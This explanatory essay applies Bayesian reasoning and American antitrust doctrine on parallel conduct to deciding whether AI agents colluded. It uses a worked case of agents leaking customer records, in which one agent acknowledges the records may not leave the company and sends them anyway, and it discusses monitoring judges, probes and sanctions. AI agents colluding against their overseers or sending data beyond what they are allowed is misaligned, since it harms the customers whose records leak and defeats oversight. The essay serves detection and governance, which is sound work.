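The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could follow a message from the agent that wrote it to the agent that acted on it. Most analysts will have weaker evidence, such as a missing approval or an odd remark, and will have to judge several pieces together. They can do this with Bayes' theorem. The analyst multiplies each explanation's current probability by the probability of the new evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

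### Two findings about the leaked records

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose people designed 95% of sequences like the one on the night of the leak, accidents produced 4.5%, and deliberate coordination produced 0.5%.

The analyst searches the company's files and finds no approved workflow that matches the sequence. The search would find no match for 5% of designed sequences, because engineers sometimes forget to file a plan, and for 90% of the others. The analyst then finds an exchange in the trace in which A tells C to send the archive, and C answers that customer records can't leave the company but it will send them anyway.

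| | Design | Accident | Deliberate coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Probability of finding no matching workflow | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Updated probability | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Probability of the exchange | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Updated probability | 13% | 23% | 64% |

For the missing workflow, the products are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, 0.045 × 0.9 = 0.0405 and 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045. They add up to 0.0925, so the probability of design is 0.0475 / 0.0925, or about 51%.

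The missing workflow makes deliberate coordination and an accident each about ten times as probable as before, so it doesn't help tell them apart. An accident was nine times as likely as coordination before the search, and it still is afterwards. The exchange is evidence for coordination over an accident, because it is 25 times as likely under coordination.

The final 64% is the probability of deliberate coordination, which includes the possibility that the employee split a theft into three requests. The probability that the agents colluded is therefore slightly lower. The exchange counts against the employee having split the theft, because agents with three unconnected requests would have little reason to write it.

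The result depends heavily on numbers that the analyst won't know well. If the analyst had started coordination at 0.05% instead of 0.5% and added the difference to design, the same findings would put coordination at 15% and make an accident the most likely explanation, at 54%. If the privacy team often grants exceptions, so that 5% rather than 1% of designed sequences contain such an exchange, design ends at 44% and coordination at 41%. The analyst should therefore report a range and say which assumption matters most.

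Finding new evidence often helps more than arguing about these assumptions. For example, the analyst could find out who owns the outside address. Suppose the owner is nobody the company deals with, and the probability of this is 0.02 under either design or an accident and 0.8 under coordination. The probability of coordination then rises from 64% to 99%. Suppose instead that the owner is the contractor in C's standing job, and the probability of this is 0.02 under design, 0.95 under an accident and 0.1 under coordination. An accident then becomes the best explanation, at 77%.

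### Evidence that overlaps

Suppose a language-model judge found the exchange between A and C, and the analyst asks a second judge to read the same transcript. In tests, the second judge flags 80% of collusive transcripts and 10% of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. If the analyst multiplies the odds of coordination by 8, the probability rises from 64% to 93%.

That calculation counts the exchange twice, because the second judge reacts to the same words. The analyst needs to know how often this judge flags transcripts containing such an exchange. If it flags 95% of them when the agents coordinated and 90% when they didn't, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06, and the probability rises from 64% to 65%.

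Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*, give the general rule for evidence of price-fixing. If C means collusion and F₁ is a fact the investigator has already counted, the strength of another fact F₂ is

P(F₂ | C, F₁) / P(F₂ | not C, F₁).

Two facts can also be stronger evidence together than separately. Kovacic and colleagues cite a court that thought sellers could lawfully raise prices by following a leader. But the court thought it extremely unlikely that, without communicating, they could do this while each kept the same municipal contracts year after year. High prices normally give sellers a reason to take one another's customers.

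*The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (Leslie, 2021) argues that American federal courts increasingly consider a piece of circumstantial evidence in isolation, find that it doesn't prove a conspiracy by itself, and then give it no weight. This mistake discards useful information. Starting from even odds, one fact that is four times as likely under collusion as without it raises the probability of collusion to 80%, and two independent facts of that strength raise it to 94%.

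### Which explanations each kind of evidence separates

The table applies the results of the earlier sections to the three explanations, on the assumption that nobody authorised the deliberate coordination.

| Evidence | Design from accident | Accident from coordination | Design from coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval records | Yes | No | Yes |
| Messages that set out a plan | Yes | Yes | No |
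| Messages that acknowledge a limit | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Activations | Weakly | Weakly | Hardly |
| Correlation after allowing for shared triggers | Partly | Partly | No |
| Reruns with messages blocked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Costly acts for the group | Somewhat | Yes | Hardly |
| Concealment from the agents' managers | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

Only three rows distinguish design from coordination well, and all of them concern authorisation. Approval records are usually the easiest to check, so the analyst should start with them, even though they can't distinguish an accident from coordination.

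Correlation is marked "partly" because it can rule out an accident in which agents responded to the same trigger, but not one in which B's change to the folder let C send the records.

The entries for activations reflect the difficulty probes have with honest teamwork. Identifying the colluders is also a problem. A method by Molinari and Bettineschi that learns without labelled examples can divide a committee of four into two pairs, but it can't identify which pair is colluding, so the analyst would need the agents' messages or actions.

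An agent that only answers its own tickets has no reason to make sacrifices for other agents. Such sacrifices, as when some agents risked their own runs in July 2026, are therefore evidence that the behavior was not accidental. They are less useful for distinguishing coordination from design, because an engineer can instruct an agent to put the team's result ahead of its own.

No row is enough by itself. *Colosseum* argues that auditors should examine messages and actions together, because either can mislead on its own. C's reply to A is much stronger evidence if C then sends the archive than if it closes the ticket and does nothing.

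### Parallel conduct in American law

Courts have long had to decide whether firms that behave alike have made an agreement. American law prohibits only the agreement, so parallel conduct alone does not prove a violation, even when every firm knows that the others will probably match its price.

Plaintiffs without a witness or an incriminating document need "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed three types: a motive to conspire, actions against the firm's own interest, and evidence that implies a traditional conspiracy. An agent's acts against its own interests resemble the second type.

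In *Matsushita Elec. Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring to sell below cost for about two decades to drive them out of business. The Supreme Court doubted that anyone would accept such long losses for uncertain profits later. The two largest American sellers still had about 40% of the market between them, so the supposed plan had not worked. The Court required evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the rivals acted independently, and it held that a claim that makes no economic sense needs more persuasive evidence than usual.

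This follows from Bayes' theorem when an explanation starts with a low probability. But the Court's reasoning about motive applies less well to AI agents. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn about a scorer that didn't exist. Agents may act on mistaken beliefs or habits from training, so the lack of a sensible motive is only weak evidence that they didn't collude.

In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court considered an earlier stage of a lawsuit, when plaintiffs have filed a complaint but can't yet demand the other side's documents. Telephone and internet customers alleged that regional phone companies had obstructed new competitors and stayed out of one another's territories. One chief executive had said that competing in another company's territory might earn "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right".

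The Court held that the complaint should be dismissed. Each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, and a complaint needs facts "plausibly suggesting (not merely consistent with)" an agreement. The Court's example of stronger evidence was several competitors making complex, unprecedented changes to their pricing at the same moment for no other apparent reason. At this stage, the facts only had to give a reasonable expectation that the documents would contain evidence of an agreement, even if an agreement was not probable.

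A company investigating its own agents can set an even lower standard for examining their logs. The Court was partly worried about the cost of searching for evidence in antitrust cases, which can be enormous, but the company already has the logs.

### Ranking plus factors

Courts have rarely ranked plus factors by strength. Kovacic and colleagues propose ranking them by likelihood ratio, and illustrate this with two kinds of behaviour and a starting probability of 25%.

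| What the firms do | If they are colluding | If they are not | Strength | Probability of collusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell sales staff to put price before volume | 15% | 0.1% | 150 | 98% |
| Keep stable market shares | 67% | 20% | 3.3 | 53% |

Cartels show the second sign, stable shares of production, far more often than the first, but it is much weaker evidence because honest firms show it too. Its strength also depends on the industry. Factories that make linerboard, the flat outer layer of cardboard boxes, run their machines at a single speed almost all year, so their shares stay stable whether or not they collude.

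Kovacic and colleagues warn against estimating the strength of such evidence from a list of convicted cartels. The list includes no honest firms, and the cartels investigators caught may differ from the ones they missed. Experiments on AI collusion have a similar problem, because many of them use agents instructed to collude. A company can at least measure how often a suspicious signal occurs in ordinary, approved work, which is one of the two rates needed to estimate the signal's strength.

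The law also recognizes some unspoken agreements. Kovacic and colleagues cite a 1939 case about film distributors, in which it was enough that the firms knew they had been invited to act together and then took part. By the same reasoning, B could have agreed to C's plan without answering its request for access. Opening the folder can serve as acceptance if the trace shows that B had first read a request describing the whole plan, but not if B had only read a request to repair a permission.

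### Hotels with the same pricing software

Recent cases about pricing software raise the question of a common cause. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), plaintiffs sued Las Vegas hotels that licensed price recommendations from the same vendor. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. As Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025) explains, the licences left each hotel free to set prices by its own judgement. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

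In July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed a similar case against Atlantic City casino-hotels to proceed. The guests who sued them alleged that the hotels sent private data on prices and occupancy to software from Cendyn, the vendor in the Las Vegas case. They said the software combined the data to recommend prices, which the hotels accepted about 90% of the time. They also alleged that high room prices were a sharp change, because the hotels had previously kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers.

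The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision Settlement and New Legislation Part 2* notes. They also hadn't alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, which Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says could have changed the court's analysis. The Third Circuit recognised that a hotel may have independent reasons to use pricing software. But according to MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026), the court thought firms rarely have a legitimate reason to give competitors confidential data. Both courts ruled on complaints, so neither decided what the hotels had done.

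AI agents running on the same model are like hotels licensing the same software, because they can behave similarly without any contact. A shared memory that passes one agent's private notes to another is more like hotels pooling their data, because it lets the agents influence one another. It is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than pooled data, though, because agents in one company often have good reasons to share information, and competing hotels seldom do.

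California had already made it easier to start such cases under state law. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith write in *AB 325 and SB 763* that AB 325 prohibits much the same conduct as before but requires less from a complaint. Plaintiffs need to make an agreement plausible but no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. The law also prohibits coercing someone to adopt a price recommended by a common pricing algorithm. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) notes that the law covers competitors' public as well as private data, and that it is unclear whether federal courts will apply the easier rule for complaints.

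Consumers are now testing California's antitrust law outside the hotel business. Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* reports on a proposed class action against fuel retailers that allegedly gave a software company their confidential data and control of their prices.

### Harm without an agreement

A buyer who pays too much is harmed whether or not the sellers made an agreement. The American Antitrust Institute urged the Ninth Circuit to rehear the Las Vegas case, and its *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) describes the software as allegedly raising prices and leaving more rooms empty. If the harm is the same, it seems odd for the law to depend on how the firms arrived at their prices. The same objection applies to agents, since a customer whose records leaked may not care whether A, B and C had a plan.

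The usual reply is that courts would struggle to say what the firms should have done differently. Two petrol stations on opposite corners can see each other's prices, and neither can set a sensible price without considering the other's. Although a court can forbid agreements between them, it can hardly order them to ignore each other's prices. Punishing parallel prices could also punish ordinary competition, in which firms often match one another's price cuts.

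This is a good reason to be careful about blame, but a weaker reason to leave the harm alone. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs on competing platforms learned to keep prices high. Chica and colleagues added a penalty for charging more than the market average, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated the collusion. The penalty depended only on the price, so they didn't have to prove an agreement. Outside a simulation, such a penalty would also affect an honest seller with unusually high costs.

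A company has more freedom with its own agents than a court has with independent firms. It can close the staging folder or require a person to approve transfers without accusing anyone.

### How much proof an action needs

The right amount of proof depends on what happens if the decision is wrong. Let p be the probability that the facts justify an action, h₁ the harm from acting when they don't, and h₂ the harm from failing to act when they do. Kovacic and colleagues show that acting causes less expected harm when

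(1 − p)h₁ < p h₂, or p > h₁ / (h₁ + h₂).

They suggest 90% as a rough threshold for a criminal conviction, which implies that convicting an innocent party does nine times as much harm as acquitting a guilty one. For an ordinary civil case the threshold is just over 50%, and the two mistakes do about equal harm. They also argue that courts could demand less proof when a public authority only wants to change a firm's future conduct.

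The next table applies the formula to the customer records, with illustrative harms and the probabilities after both findings.

| Action | What has to be true | h₁ compared with h₂ | Threshold | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the transfer | Nobody authorised the outcome | One-ninth | 10% | 87% |
| Restrict the agents' access and messages | There was deliberate coordination | Equal | 50% | 64% |
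| Blame the agents and stop using them | The agents colluded | 3 times | 75% | At most 64% |
| Blame the model's developer | The agents colluded because of their training | 4 times | 80% | Lower |
| Accuse an employee of directing them | That employee arranged the leak | 9 times | 90% | Much lower |

The company didn't need the exchange between A and C to justify a pause. After the analyst found no matching workflow, the probability that the outcome was unauthorised was already about 49%, and the company had as much reason to stop the transfer if it was an accident as if it was a conspiracy.

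Blaming the developer requires evidence that training caused the collusion, as well as evidence that the agents colluded. If the analyst thinks there is an even chance that the company's own instructions caused the behaviour, the probability that training caused it is at most 32%. Rerunning the agents with neutral instructions would help distinguish the two causes, as would reports of similar behaviour at other companies that use the model. Accusing an employee requires evidence about that person, such as the requests they sent or a payment from whoever received the records.

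Idowu and colleagues propose a similar escalation. A low-confidence flag leads to closer scrutiny, stronger evidence leads to an audit and perhaps limits on communication, and only high confidence leads to sanctions. These could start with excluding an agent from valuable work and end with a permanent ban.

They consider attribution the main obstacle to sanctions, since it is extremely hard to identify which training episodes or parts of a network produced collusion. Sanctions could therefore penalise an operator for behaviour it never programmed. Actions are easier to attribute. An analyst may be confident that C sent the archive after accepting A's assignment, but still not know whether to blame the developer.

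Even a correct decision to sanction an agent may accomplish little. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can replace a banned model with a slightly altered copy and give it a clean reputation. Similarly, if the company restarts C without its memory, that could end a habit C learned on the job, as in Cahyono's experiments, but it would not remove a tendency from training, which would remain in C and in every other agent that runs on the same model.

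### The cost of stopping an honest team

Suppose a leak costs $20,000, and pausing a transfer for an hour costs $500 and would prevent the leak. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability that the transfer is unauthorised is above 500 / 20,500, or about 2.4%. If nobody reviews the case for a week and the delay costs $10,000, the threshold rises to 33%. At a probability of 5%, the company should therefore pause for an hour but not for a week. A company that wants to pause workflows on weak evidence needs someone available to review them quickly.

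The pause can do damage. If it interrupts a migration halfway, some customer records may be on the old system and others on the new one. Engineers can reduce this risk by choosing points where each workflow can stop safely and saving its state so it can resume.

Permanent penalties cause a less visible harm, which Idowu and colleagues call a chilling effect. Agents that lose reward whenever they appear to coordinate may stop cooperating on legitimate work. B might learn never to repair a permission that another agent needs, and the company would notice only more failed backups.

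Idowu and colleagues see no universal line between useful cooperation and collusion. They recommend setting a baseline for each kind of work, but acknowledge that nobody may know what normal behaviour looks like in new uses of AI. A company can build a baseline from approved jobs, as long as it includes unusual ones such as migrations and emergency repairs. Without them, the detector will probably raise most of its false alarms during those jobs, when interrupting engineers is most disruptive.

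Rewarding agents for reporting one another could uncover some collusion, but agents might file false reports to earn the reward or harm a competitor. An agent's report should therefore prompt a check of the records, and the company should not punish anyone based on the report alone. Idowu and colleagues also recommend that the team responsible for agents' performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. That team has an incentive to set them too high, while a security team accountable only for missed leaks has an incentive to set them too low. Whoever sets the thresholds should therefore also be accountable for the honest work that the company stops.
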